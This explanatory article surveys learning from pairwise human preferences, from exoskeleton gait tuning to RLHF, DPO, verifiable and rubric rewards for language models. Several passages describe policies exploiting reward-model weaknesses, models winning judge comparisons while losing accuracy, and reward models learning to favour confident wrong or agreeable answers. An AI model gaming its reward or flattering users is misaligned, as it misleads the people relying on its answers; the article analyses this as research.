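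Amazon compared ten rankings in all 45 pairs at once and combined the statistically significant results. If A significantly beats B and B significantly beats C, the method places A above C even if the direct comparison between A and C is not significant. This sorted the ten rankings into five levels, with one ranking in the first and five tied in the second. Bi and colleagues estimate that A/B tests would have taken more than three times as long and used 2.5 times the traffic. They found no cycles, but their method can detect a cycle only if every comparison in it is significant.

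The results from GESIS Search suggest that a bandit algorithm would have spared users many poor recommendations, but would still have needed months to choose between the best two methods, Nomic and mpnet. By the standard that Interleaved Filter uses, with a horizon equal to the total number of clicks in the study, about 210 clicks would have been enough to drop word matching after comparing it with Nomic. The study collected 1,068 clicks for that pair, and more than 3,000 for word matching's other comparisons. Separating Nomic from mpnet by the same standard would have taken about 4,200 clicks, three times as many as the study collected for that pair.

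## Robots, exoskeletons and medical devices

A robot or a body-worn device often has to learn from one person, who may be willing to make only twenty or thirty comparisons. A busy website can collect thousands, with only a few from each visitor.

A household robot usually lacks a reward because nobody can write the formula for it, while an exoskeleton lacks one because only the wearer can feel how comfortable it is. Engineers can get more feedback on the robot, because a person can watch a short video of it in seconds but has to walk in the exoskeleton to try a gait.

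### Behaviour that people recognise but can't specify

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train systems on tasks where people recognise good behaviour but may not be able to demonstrate it. A person can't easily show a robot how to move if its body has many joints and looks nothing like a human's. Their method runs three processes at the same time:

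1. A policy controls a simulated robot, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the predicted reward.
2. The system takes pairs of clips from the robot's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a person. She picks the better clip, calls them equal or says that she can't compare them.
3. The system refits its reward model to all the answers so far.

The reward model gives each step a reward, and the Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between two clips' total rewards into the probability that a person prefers one to the other. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps this probability at 95%. Otherwise, one careless answer about an obvious pair could badly distort the fitted rewards. They found that collecting comparisons throughout training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses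 in the reward model, which is the main danger in overoptimisation.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" first tested its method on eight simulated robotics tasks and a set of Atari games. All of these had a numerical reward, which was hidden from the system and used to check its results. For the robotics tasks, contractors made 700 comparisons at three to five seconds each, which took between 35 minutes and an hour. That was enough to nearly match training on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the system learned to play most of them competitively.

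The backflip was a better test of the need for comparisons because it had no ready-made reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a simulated one-legged robot learned it from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, the robot trained on that reward managed the flip but looked much less elegant. This is the researchers' opinion of their own work, but it fits the idea that a formula for turning over and landing is easier to write than one for grace.

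In the same year, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, studied how to ask fewer questions, using simulated driving and treating the reward as a weighted sum of features. Suppose the only features are speed and distance from the car ahead. In one clip the car drives 10 km/h faster than in the other but 5 metres closer. If a person prefers the slower clip, a metre of distance must matter to her more than twice as much as 1 km/h of speed. Her answer therefore makes a range of weights unlikely.

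Their system designs each pair of clips so that the answer is expected to rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible. In simulation, it found the right reward faster than methods that didn't choose or design their questions this way. In a later study with people, the system learned similar driving rewards from different participants.

Even well-chosen comparisons provide at most one bit of information each. For this reason, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, call learning from preferences alone very inefficient and combine it with demonstrations. The weighted sum is also a limitation because someone has to choose its features. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, replace the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a more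 flexible kind of model that exoskeleton researchers also use.

More recent work has looked for feedback that doesn't require a person to watch every attempt. For example, the reward model in *CriticHack* (2026) scores robots from images, but it makes errors when a policy is optimised against it, which is a reason to keep checking such models against human judgments.

### Finding a comfortable gait

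Cameras cannot show how comfortable an exoskeleton is. Tucker and colleagues developed the CoSpar algorithm to find a comfortable gait for each wearer of the Atalante exoskeleton. Calculating a stable gait takes time, so they prepared a library of gaits in advance. In the main experiment, the gaits differed only in step length, with 15 values from 8 to 18 centimetres. The researchers spaced these values according to how well wearers could tell neighbouring gaits apart.

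CoSpar represents comfort with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves that each assign a latent reward to every step length. Before the first trial, CoSpar assumes only that similar step lengths feel similar. With the study's settings and the usual form of the kernel, the rewards of neighbouring step lengths have a correlation of about 0.97, while those of the shortest and longest are almost uncorrelated. One comparison therefore changes the estimates for several gaits.

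Each trial then has four steps:

1. The algorithm draws one curve at random from the distribution and selects the gait with the highest reward on that curve.
2. The wearer walks in that gait until she feels ready to judge it.
3. She says whether she liked it more or less than the previous gait, or that she has no preference. She can also ask for a longer or shorter step.
4. The algorithm updates the distribution, so that curves which fit her answers become more likely.

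Drawing a random curve is called posterior sampling. The algorithm selects each gait with a probability equal to its chance of being the best under the model. Early on, many gaits have a reasonable chance of being the best, so the wearer tries a wide range. Later, most of her trials are close to her favourite, which matters because she has to walk in every gait the algorithm tests.

The algorithm compares each gait only with the one before because wearers had trouble remembering more than two trials at once. This also yields more comparisons, since 150 trials give 149 comparisons this way but only 75 if each comparison uses two new trials. In simulations, using a new pair each time led to the slowest learning.

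If the wearer asks for a longer step, the algorithm records that she prefers the suggested gait to the one she just tried. She could ask for a change of 1 or 2 centimetres. These suggestions improved learning in every simulated setting. However, the wearer is predicting how the new gait would feel, so the algorithm can give a suggestion less weight than a comparison.

Three able-bodied people each completed 20 trials. They then walked in the gait the model rated highest, one it rated as average and the one it rated lowest, in random order and without knowing which was which. All three people ranked the gaits in the order the model predicted. If they had ranked them at random, the chance of this would have been 1 in 216. One of them also took part in two sessions that varied a second setting, step duration or step width, and the rankings again agreed with the model.

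This is good evidence that the model had learned something about each person. But telling the best gait from the worst is fairly easy, and the test doesn't show that the top-rated gait was better than similar gaits.

### From one setting to six

A real gait has many settings. Six settings give a million possible gaits, and CoSpar would need a table of a trillion numbers to record how those gaits relate to each other. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* introduces LineCoSpar, a version that avoids such a large table. Before each trial, it draws a random line through the current best gait. Moving along one line might make the steps both longer and slower, for example. It then considers only the gaits on that line and those that the wearer has already tried or suggested.

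Six able-bodied people who had never used an exoskeleton completed 30 trials each, in about an hour of testing. The researchers then had each person compare the gait that the model rated highest with four random ones, without telling them that this final check had begun. The table shows how many of these comparisons the top-rated gait won and how well two formulas predicted each person's preferences.

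| Person | Height | Step length in top-rated gait | Wins against random gaits | Predicted by static formula | Predicted by dynamic formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185 cm | 8.4 cm | 3 of 4 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 167 cm | 13.6 cm | 4 of 4 | 75% | 100% |
| 3 | 164 cm | 13.7 cm | 4 of 4 | 37.5% | 50% |
| 4 | 180 cm | 12.7 cm | 1 of 4 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 163 cm | 16.1 cm | 4 of 4 | 100% | 12.5% |
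| 6 | 166 cm | 17.7 cm | 4 of 4 | 75% | 37.5% |

The top-rated gait won 20 of the 24 comparisons, but only one of four for the fourth person. This could be bad luck, since a gait with an 80% chance of winning each comparison would do this poorly for at least one of six people about 15% of the time.

The tallest person's top-rated gait had the shortest steps, so simply matching step length to height would have suited this group poorly. The two formulas come from the study of balance in walking robots. The static one favours gaits that keep the body's centre of mass close to the point where the foot presses on the ground. The dynamic one favours gaits where the moving foot lands close to its target.

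The researchers write that the dynamic formula captures the preferences of everyone except the fifth person. Their figures don't quite support this, because the formula did no better than chance for the third and sixth people. The clearest result is that the first and fifth people differed. The dynamic formula predicted all of the first person's preferences and almost none of the fifth's, while the static formula predicted all of the fifth's. If a formula can describe comfort, it probably varies between wearers, and comparisons are needed to find the one that fits each wearer.

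### Comfort and energy use

Energy use is a poor measure for tuning Atalante but a useful one for lighter devices that only assist a person who is already walking. Several groups have tuned such devices to minimise it.

Measuring an exoskeleton wearer's energy use is slow. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, each measurement required five minutes of walking, and only the last three minutes counted because the wearer's breathing had to settle first. A session of 20 comparisons and a final check took about 21 minutes, while measuring energy use for the 40 settings compared would have taken more than three hours.

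This study uses a 3.8-kilogram hip exoskeleton. Six numbers define how its push on the thigh changes during a stride. For each comparison, the algorithm picks two settings that combine a high estimated reward with high uncertainty, giving more weight to uncertainty when choosing the first. It searches mainly in the region the wearer has liked so far. Its kernel, from Bıyık and colleagues, fixes the zero of the reward scale by giving one starting setting a reward of zero.

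Five healthy adults used the device at three walking speeds. In the final checks, they preferred the algorithm's setting to a random one 90.7% of the time. They were more likely to choose the random setting when it closely resembled the algorithm's, as expected if people are unsure when two settings are similar.

The researchers also measured energy use in two or three of the participants. With the preferred settings, it was 14.5% to 15.4% lower than with the device switched off. Part of that reduction only offsets the effort of carrying the device. Compared with walking without it, energy use was 8.6% to 13.0% lower.

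These results show that a comfortable setting can also save energy, but the researchers didn't measure energy use at any other powered setting, so we can't tell whether the most comfortable setting saves the most. A test of muscle activity did compare preferred settings with random ones. In two participants, the random settings raised peak muscle activity by 19% at one speed and 23% at another, so the preferred settings took less effort, at least for these two.

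A direct test would be to tune the device twice for the same people, once for energy and once for comfort, and compare the settings. The settings could easily differ, since a wearer might accept a more tiring one that makes her feel steadier. If they did, the engineers would have to decide what the device is for. Energy may matter more than comfort to someone who gets exhausted on the way to the shops, but not to someone who is afraid of falling.

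### Preferences at different speeds and loads

The best exoskeleton setting for a slow walk may be wrong for a fast one. Learning a setting separately for each speed multiplies the number of trials, but ignoring speed may give a setting that doesn't suit any of the speeds. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (Baek, Park and Kim, 2026) proposes using a comparison at one speed as weaker evidence about nearby speeds too. The method multiplies the similarity between two settings by the similarity between the conditions in which the wearer tried them.

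Nine healthy adults took part. Six wore an ankle exoskeleton on a treadmill and tried 101 settings at each of three speeds. Three of these six and the three other participants wore an elbow exoskeleton and lifted weights in five conditions that differed in the load and the number of unassisted lifts done beforehand. After each trial, participants rated the setting as acceptable, ambiguous or unacceptable and compared it with the previous one.

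The researchers used all the answers to estimate each person's preference landscape in each condition, meaning the latent reward of every possible setting. Similar conditions tended to have similar landscapes. At higher walking speeds, people generally preferred a stronger push that came earlier in the stride.

The researchers then tested how well a model could reproduce these landscapes from only five trials per condition. The table shows the average correlation between the model's landscapes and those fitted to all the data.

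| How the model uses other conditions | Ankle | Elbow |
|---|---|---|
| Gives more weight to similar ones | 0.720 | 0.526 |
| Ignores them | 0.644 | 0.476 |
| Treats all conditions as the same | 0.644 | 0.392 |

A model that ignored the other conditions would have needed about eight trials at each walking speed to do as well as the compromise did with five. For the elbow, it would have needed six. In simulations where preferences in different conditions were unrelated, sharing data made the results worse, so the benefit depends on preferences changing smoothly between conditions.

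The landscapes are estimates from a similar model, which makes these correlations hard to interpret. Predicting answers that the model had not seen is a stricter test. After five trials per speed for the ankle device, Baek and colleagues' model assigned a typical probability of about 44% to the person's actual answer, compared with 43% for separate models. The three possible answers were the two settings and a tie, so random guessing would give 33%. For the elbow, the figures were about 37% and 36%. The improvement was consistent across participants but small, and no one has yet used the method to adjust a device while a person wears it.

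### Hearing aids and spinal-cord stimulation

Hearing aids and spinal-cord stimulators raise a similar problem. An audiologist can measure the quietest tone a person hears, but not how natural a voice sounds to that person. A stimulator's settings determine the current it delivers, but only the patient can feel how much pain remains.

Hearing aids are well suited to comparisons. A wearer can listen to the same recorded sentence with two settings a few seconds apart, so she has little to remember, and listening tires her less than walking. Her preference may depend on the situation: a setting that makes speech clear in a restaurant could sound harsh at home. Sharing data between similar situations might therefore help here too. A 2010 method by Birlutiu, Groot and Heskes, which Baek and colleagues cite as a forerunner, shares information between related preference-learning tasks and was designed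 with hearing aids in mind.

Learning a patient's preferences for spinal-cord stimulation is harder if relief builds up slowly. A patient who tries each setting for a day would have to compare today's pain with her memory of yesterday's, and her pain may change for reasons unrelated to the device. A clinician could check how consistent her answers are by returning to an earlier setting without telling her, but that would use up some of the few available comparisons.

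### Practical limits

Fatigue limits how many settings a person can try. In the hip-exoskeleton study, participants rested for five minutes after every 15 minutes of walking and stopped after two hours a day. Fatigue can also change what people want. In Baek and colleagues' elbow experiment, participants tended to prefer stronger and earlier help after 30 unassisted lifts. Settings chosen in a tiring session may therefore suit the wearer best when tired. Tiredness may not have caused the change, however, because participants always did the fresh conditions first and had more practice by the time they did the fatigued ones.

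Experience with a device can change preferences too. In the ankle study, a strong push at a bad moment may have made people dislike later strong pushes, even well-timed ones. The usual model assumes a fixed reward, so it would treat such a change as noise. Giving older answers less weight could help, but it reduces the already small amount of data.

Ties are common when settings feel alike, and how an algorithm handles them matters more when there are only twenty answers. LineCoSpar ignores ties. The hip-exoskeleton algorithm counts a tie as one vote for each setting, which pulls their estimated rewards closer together. Baek and colleagues model ties directly, and their model gives about a 55% chance of a tie when two settings have equal rewards.

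The researchers also asked participants to answer again whenever a comparison contradicted their ratings, until the conflict disappeared, and kept only the final answers. This removes some mistakes but also hides how often people were inconsistent, so the data may make preferences look steadier than they are.

An algorithm that experiments on a person's body must not try anything dangerous. All these studies limited the settings in advance, and Atalante's library contained only gaits that the researchers had already calculated to be stable. In the LineCoSpar study, wearers also controlled when each walk started and stopped. Limiting the settings makes exploration safer but may exclude the best one. Two of the six people in the LineCoSpar study had top-rated step lengths within half a centimetre of the shortest or longest allowed, so they might have preferred steps outside that range.

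The most important limit may be that everyone in these four exoskeleton studies was healthy or able-bodied, although Atalante is for people who have difficulty walking. The LineCoSpar researchers expect people with paraplegia to have different preferences. Patients may also tire sooner or have less feeling in their legs, which would make it harder for them to compare options. An algorithm that needs 30 trials with a healthy volunteer might need more with a patient, even if the patient can't complete 30.

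## Language models

The reward for a language model's response may be measurable for one part of the response and not for another. Suppose a tenant pastes in her lease and asks for a summary and the total rent over three years. If the rent is £950 a month, a program can check that the response gives the total as £34,200, but it can't check whether the summary is good.

The quality of the lease summary fails all four tests for a measurable reward. Readers have no common unit for how helpful a summary is. Counting the clauses it mentions would reward padding. If it leaves out the notice period, the tenant may not find out until she tries to move. Nobody can write a formula that weighs a friendly tone against a missing detail. But she could read the lease and two summaries and say which summary served her better.

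### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Mehta and colleagues trace the standard form of RLHF for language models to work on summaries by Stiennon and colleagues in 2020 and to the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues. It has four steps:

1. Engineers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on examples of good responses. The result is called the reference policy.
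2. The reference policy writes several responses to each prompt, and people rank them.
3. Engineers fit a reward model to the comparisons by maximum likelihood.
4. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

Step 2 can take a lot of human work. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, which produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairwise comparisons.

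Step 4 needs no further human work, because the reward model can score as many new responses as the engineers like. To limit overoptimisation, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so that a response a to prompt x earns

r(x, a) − β log[ π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x) ]

where r is the learned reward, π(a | x) is the probability that the model being trained writes a, π_ref(a | x) is the same probability under the reference policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and training has made a response a thousand times more likely, the penalty is about 0.7. A learned reward of 2 then counts as only 1.3.

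### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2023 that a team can skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from a known result about the penalised reward. If r were known, the policy with the highest average penalised reward would be

π(a | x) = π_ref(a | x) · e^(r(x, a)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

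r(x, a) = β log[ π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x) ] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can calculate Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for every response to a prompt, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from another, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference. Putting that difference into the model gives the DPO loss for a comparison in which people preferred w to l:

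Loss = −log σ( β log[ π(w | x) / π_ref(w | x) ] − β log[ π(l | x) / π_ref(l | x) ] )

Training adjusts the language model to reduce the average of this loss over all the comparisons. The language model therefore acts as its own reward model, and its reward for a response depends on how much more likely the response has become since training began.

At the start of training, π equals π_ref, so the model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred. With β at 0.1, raising this to 73% for the preferred response requires it to become about 22,000 times more likely relative to the other one. A response is a long chain of words or word fragments, called tokens, so small changes in the probability of each token multiply into a large change for the whole response. If both responses have 200 tokens, the model only needs to raise the probability of each token in the preferred response by about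 2.5% and lower those in the other by the same proportion.

The loss depends only on the relative likelihood of the two responses, so it can fall even when the model becomes less likely to write the preferred one. This happens, for example, if the preferred response becomes half as likely and the other becomes a tenth as likely.

DPO is simpler than RLHF, but dropping the reward model may not always be wise. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated a language model continually as new comparisons arrived, and the versions they tried without a reward model were not competitive with the version that had one.

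### Rewards that a program can check

Training a model to calculate the tenant's total rent requires neither comparisons nor a reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a system can have the model answer the question eight times, give each answer a reward of 1 if it is £34,200 and 0 otherwise, and make the correct answers more likely.

One common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. If two answers in a group of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so the difference is +0.75 for a correct answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. The algorithm then adjusts these differences for the spread of the rewards. If all eight answers are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

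*Open Rubric System* (2026) credits such rewards with large gains in mathematics and coding. Those tasks always had measurable rewards, but developers now train on the measurements, so they have to rely on comparisons for fewer tasks.

However, checking only the final answer can miss errors in the reasoning. A response that wrongly takes 10% off the rent and then wrongly counts 40 months also arrives at £34,200 and gets full marks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that adds criteria that penalise bad reasoning steps even when the final answer is right.

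### Rubrics and model judges

Researchers have tried to approximate a check for tasks such as the lease summary. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives each prompt its own rubric, a checklist of what a good response should contain. A language model judge scores each response against the rubric, and GRPO uses the scores as rewards for training.

A rubric for the lease summary might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | How to decide |
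|---|---|---|
| Gives the notice period correctly | 4 | Compare with the lease |
| Says who pays for repairs | 3 | Compare with the lease |
| Uses plain language | 2 | Judgment |
| Has fewer than 200 words | 1 | Count |

A summary that meets every criterion except the one on repairs scores 7 out of 10. The word count can be measured, and the first two criteria nearly can, because almost everyone who checked the lease would agree on them. Whether the language is plain is a matter of judgment, which the judge model now makes instead of a person. Someone also had to decide that these four criteria matter and that the notice period should count four times as much as brevity.

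The rubric therefore measures whether the summary meets the criteria, which doesn't guarantee that the summary is good. If the rubric doesn't mention that the lease lets the landlord double the rent after a year, a summary that leaves this out can still score 10.

The source of the criteria determines whose judgment the system learns. The survey describes one project that replaced programmed checks of complex instructions with short criteria written by experts. In models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, the gains carried over to new tests. Another project, QuRL, draws its criteria for open-ended questions from web pages. A third used verifiable rewards for questions with a definite answer and rubric rewards for open-ended ones, and the combination did better than either alone.

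Other methods derive the rubric from comparisons. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which deals with models that handle images as well as text, generates five candidate rubrics for each pair of outputs that someone has already compared. It then checks whether a judge using each rubric prefers the output that the person preferred, and revises or discards the rubric if not. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains both the rubric writer and the judge to reproduce people's preferences. A rubric may be easier to inspect than a reward model's single score, but what counts as good still depends on the comparisons.

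| Source of the reward | Does it measure the reward? | Where the human judgment goes |
|---|---|---|
| Known answer or unit tests | Yes, for whatever the check covers | Into choosing the check |
| Rubric written by experts | Partly, for criteria that are matters of fact | Into the criteria and their weights |
| Rubric drawn from web pages | Partly, if the pages are right | To the authors of the pages |
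| Rubric derived from comparisons | No | Into the original comparisons |
| Model judge without a rubric | No | Into the judge's training and instructions |

### Training on pairs that nobody judged

Some developers make preference pairs without asking a person or a model to judge them. They give the same prompt to a large and a small model from the same family and assume the large model's response is better.

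*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary preference labels with a rule that always prefers the response of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to that of a 0.6-billion-parameter one. For the ordinary labels, a large language model judged two responses chosen at random from a pool written by 30 models. Training used DPO and started from the same 8-billion-parameter model and the same set of prompts in both cases.

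The rule raised the average score on four benchmarks by 13.7 percentage points, while the judged random pairs raised it by 4.6. Much of the difference came from AlpacaEval 2, which is meant to reflect human preferences, but the rule also produced larger gains in mathematics (5.5 points against 2.4), following instructions (4.7 against 2.8) and avoiding common falsehoods (13.0 against 5.6).

The result reversed when Melikidze and colleagues trained reward models on the same data. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose by 27.8 points with the judged pairs and by only 10.0 with the rule. They attribute this to a lack of diversity. Always comparing the same two models probably trains a reward model to detect features specific to those two, which helps little in judging responses from other sources.

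The rule doesn't measure the reward either. It relies on earlier evidence that larger models usually write better responses, and it would be a poor way to teach preferences the larger model doesn't already satisfy. If both models write long-winded summaries, no pair will show that the tenant wants a short one.

### Choosing which responses to compare

A team that needs judgments can try to use fewer labels by carefully choosing which pairs to compare. Several groups treat this choice as a contextual dueling bandit problem, with prompts as the contexts.

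Mehta and colleagues adapted AE-Borda, which picks the contexts where the best action is most uncertain, to work with DPO. Their version draws a large batch of prompts and generates responses from both the current model and the reference policy. It scores each of the current model's responses by its chance of being preferred to one from the reference policy. It estimates the uncertainty in that chance by running the model several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much the probabilities change. It then collects comparisons only on the selected prompts.

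Mehta and colleagues tested their method with GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B on four datasets, though not every model on every dataset. Two were existing collections of chatbot dialogues and Reddit comments, and the others covered haiku and questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. With a limited number of labels, the method performed up to about 13% better than the alternatives. But GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels and GPT-4o judged the results, which the researchers call somewhat noisy because they could do only a few repeat runs.

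*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) saves labels by training on the model's own predictions when they are confident enough. The method collects no label when the model being trained predicts a reward gap of 1.5 or more between two responses, which corresponds to 82% confidence. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on six benchmarks.

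| Training | Labels used | Average score | Average without TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond demonstrations | 0 | 57.29 | 60.68 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 | 62.04 |
| DPO, all labels | 62,000 | 58.66 | 62.01 |
| Asking only when unsure | 32,000 | 59.01 | 61.70 |

Ji and colleagues conclude that their method does better than DPO with about half the labels. Its average score across six benchmarks was higher, but DPO had also made nearly all of its gains by 35,700 labels. The method's lead comes from TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, where it scored 45.5 and DPO scored 41.9. Across the other five benchmarks, it did slightly worse than DPO.

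The improvement doesn't seem to come from choosing which pairs to label. When Ji and colleagues left out the model's own predictions and trained only on the pairs it was unsure about, the highest average score was 58.50, with 43,000 labels. Stopping ordinary DPO early gave a higher score with fewer labels. These benchmarks have known answers, so they don't measure whether people would prefer the resulting model's responses.

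Neural dueling bandits are further from practical use. In *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to predict the reward. Their algorithm picks the context where two options differ most from anything compared so far, then compares the option that looks best with another that might be better. They prove that, if the network is wide enough, the loss in the worst context shrinks roughly as 1/√T, where T is the number of comparisons. In simulations with ten options, the version based on upper confidence bounds had the smallest worst-case loss for two of three reward functions. They leave language models to future work.

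Verma and colleagues' earlier paper on neural dueling bandits is more directly related to RLHF. It bounds the error in a network's estimate of the reward difference between two options, and a reward model must estimate the same difference accurately. The bound again requires a very wide network, so it offers little assurance about the reward models developers train in practice.

### Why finding the best response is not enough

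Melikidze and colleagues tested whether methods from the dueling-bandit literature produce good training data. For each prompt, the methods chose two responses from the pool written by 30 models. The table shows the improvement over the starting model in percentage points. Differences below 0.8 points in the first results column and 2 points in the second could be noise.

| How the pair was chosen | Responses judged per prompt | Gain on four benchmarks | Gain as a reward model |
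|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax (dueling bandit) | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson Sampling (dueling bandit) | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB (dueling bandit) | 2 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS (new) | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB (new) | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst of all responses | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |

All three dueling-bandit methods did worse than random choice on the benchmarks. Double Thompson Sampling and MaxMinLCB found good responses, so they often compared two good ones. This keeps regret low. Low regret matters when the person comparing the options has to use them, which a paid judge does not. DPO learns from the contrast between the two responses, and two nearly equal responses provide little contrast and an unreliable label.

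The two new methods look for pairs with a large gap. DRTS draws random rewards that fit the evidence so far and takes the best response under one draw and the worst under another. DeltaUCB takes the pair in which one response could most plausibly beat the other by a wide margin. The model did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen in these ways than with 60,000 random pairs.

This need not conflict with the result that close comparisons provide the most information about a reward gap. Close comparisons help measure the gap precisely, but a team training a model wants to move the model away from bad responses. DRTS and DeltaUCB were also among the best with two training methods other than DPO, and they needed far fewer pairs to reach their top scores, although random pairs did remarkably well once there were enough of them.

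*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that also favoured pairs with a large predicted gap, after picking the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write. With models of up to 7 billion parameters and several judges, the method did no better than random choice at producing responses that the judges preferred, and it made each round of training about 20 times slower.

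The two studies may have reached different results because they drew their pairs from different pools. Melikidze and colleagues chose among responses from 30 models of very different quality. Oh and colleagues used only responses from the model being trained, so even the two responses with the largest predicted gap may not have differed much. The question is still open, because Oh and colleagues tested only one way of choosing pairs, and Mehta and colleagues did find a benefit with responses from the model being trained.

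The extra computing matters most when a model supplies the labels within seconds. When a specialist needs an hour for each comparison, a slower algorithm could easily be worthwhile if it needs fewer comparisons.

### Whether large developers choose pairs this way

The largest reported reduction in comparisons comes from Google DeepMind, where Asghari and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with fewer than 20,000 comparisons and matched the results of ordinary RLHF with 200,000. Their system updates the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons. It also trains several small networks on top of a shared one and uses how much their outputs differ to estimate how uncertain the reward is. It chooses which responses to compare based on this estimate.

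Choosing the pairs accounts for only part of the tenfold saving that Asghari and colleagues report. Their system also kept collecting responses from the model as it improved, while the ordinary RLHF in the comparison collected all its responses from the original model. Oh and colleagues used the improving model for both of their methods, so their test isolates the effect of choosing the pairs.

Asghari and colleagues also expect that a million comparisons with their method would match a billion with ordinary RLHF. They extrapolated this from a result measured with 20,000 comparisons, a fiftieth as many. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated the raters' choices according to the Bradley-Terry model, and it also evaluated the final results. Real raters may be less consistent, and they may disagree with each other in ways that a single reward can't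 represent.

The experiment shows that a large developer is interested in choosing pairs this way, and its prompts came from a collection that Google routinely uses to train models. But it isn't evidence that Google trains its products this way.

More is known about models whose developers publish their methods. According to Melikidze and colleagues, Zephyr, Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 learned from pairs of responses that a language model had judged, and the rule for choosing pairs was the same for every prompt. Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 used the rule that labels the larger model's response as the preferred one. None of these approaches uses earlier answers to decide what to compare next, so none is a dueling bandit. In the experiments on choosing pairs described here, the language models trained had at most 9 billion parameters, and Oh and colleagues say the effect at 70 billion or more could be in either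 direction.

### When raters reward the wrong thing

Comparisons can also be consistent and still favour the wrong response. Suppose raters compare two answers to a difficult tax question. The first is correct but cautious, and the second is wrong but confident. One rater in five knows enough tax law to pick the correct answer. The others can't tell, and 70% of them pick the confident one, so the wrong answer wins 56% of the comparisons. Asking a thousand raters instead of fifty would measure this preference more precisely, but the wrong answer would still be preferred. A reward model fitted to such comparisons will learn to reward confidence.

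People may also prefer an answer because it agrees with them. If a tenant says she is sure she can end her lease whenever she likes, she may prefer whichever summary of the lease doesn't contradict her. She will only learn which summary was better when the landlord asks for two more months' rent.

Model judges have weaknesses of their own, so they don't necessarily fix this. Melikidze and colleagues' judge scores each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, following instructions, honesty and helpfulness, and the response with the higher average wins. A wrong answer that scores 2 for truthfulness and 5, 4 and 5 for the rest averages 4. A correct but unhelpful one that scores 5, 4, 5 and 1 averages 3.75 and loses. Truthfulness gets a quarter of the weight, which is easy to overlook because the training data record only which response won.

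Oh and colleagues show that a judge's approval can differ widely from quality. With DeBERTa, a small and fairly weak model, as the judge, some of their models won more than 90% of comparisons with the model they started from, even though their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 percentage points. The benchmark questions have known answers, so a difference in taste can't explain the drop. With a stronger reward model as the judge, the win rates for one of the models were only 50% to 60%, which was probably a more accurate measure of quality.

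This suggests tracking some measurable skill during preference training and stopping if it falls, which takes little extra work. Choosing pairs carefully may also help preserve skills, even when it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. For Gemma-2B, the most fragile model in the study, random choice lowered benchmark accuracy by an average of 9.6 points with one safety judge, because some runs collapsed. Active choice left it almost unchanged (+0.1 points). The difference was much smaller for the two stronger models trained on the same task.

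When a dataset already contains the correct answers to factual questions, a team can set the preference labels in advance, and nobody has to judge whether an answer sounds convincing. Mehta and colleagues did this with 217,000 *Jeopardy!* questions. They paired each correct answer with a plausible wrong one and ranked correct answers first, saying nothing second, and wrong answers last.

The trained models almost never stayed silent when they would have been right. Choosing questions with AE-Borda rather than at random made them stay silent more often when they would have been wrong, but they still answered most of those questions. Training on an existing set of pairs produced more silence on such questions than training on the model's own responses, probably because a model that rarely stays silent gives the judge few chances to reward silence.

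Long expert work, such as a 30-page legal opinion, has no answer key, and most raters can't check its claims. Rubrics help somewhat. A lawyer could spend a day writing a rubric for one such opinion, and a judge model could then apply it to thousands of drafts, so the lawyer wouldn't have to compare the drafts in pairs.

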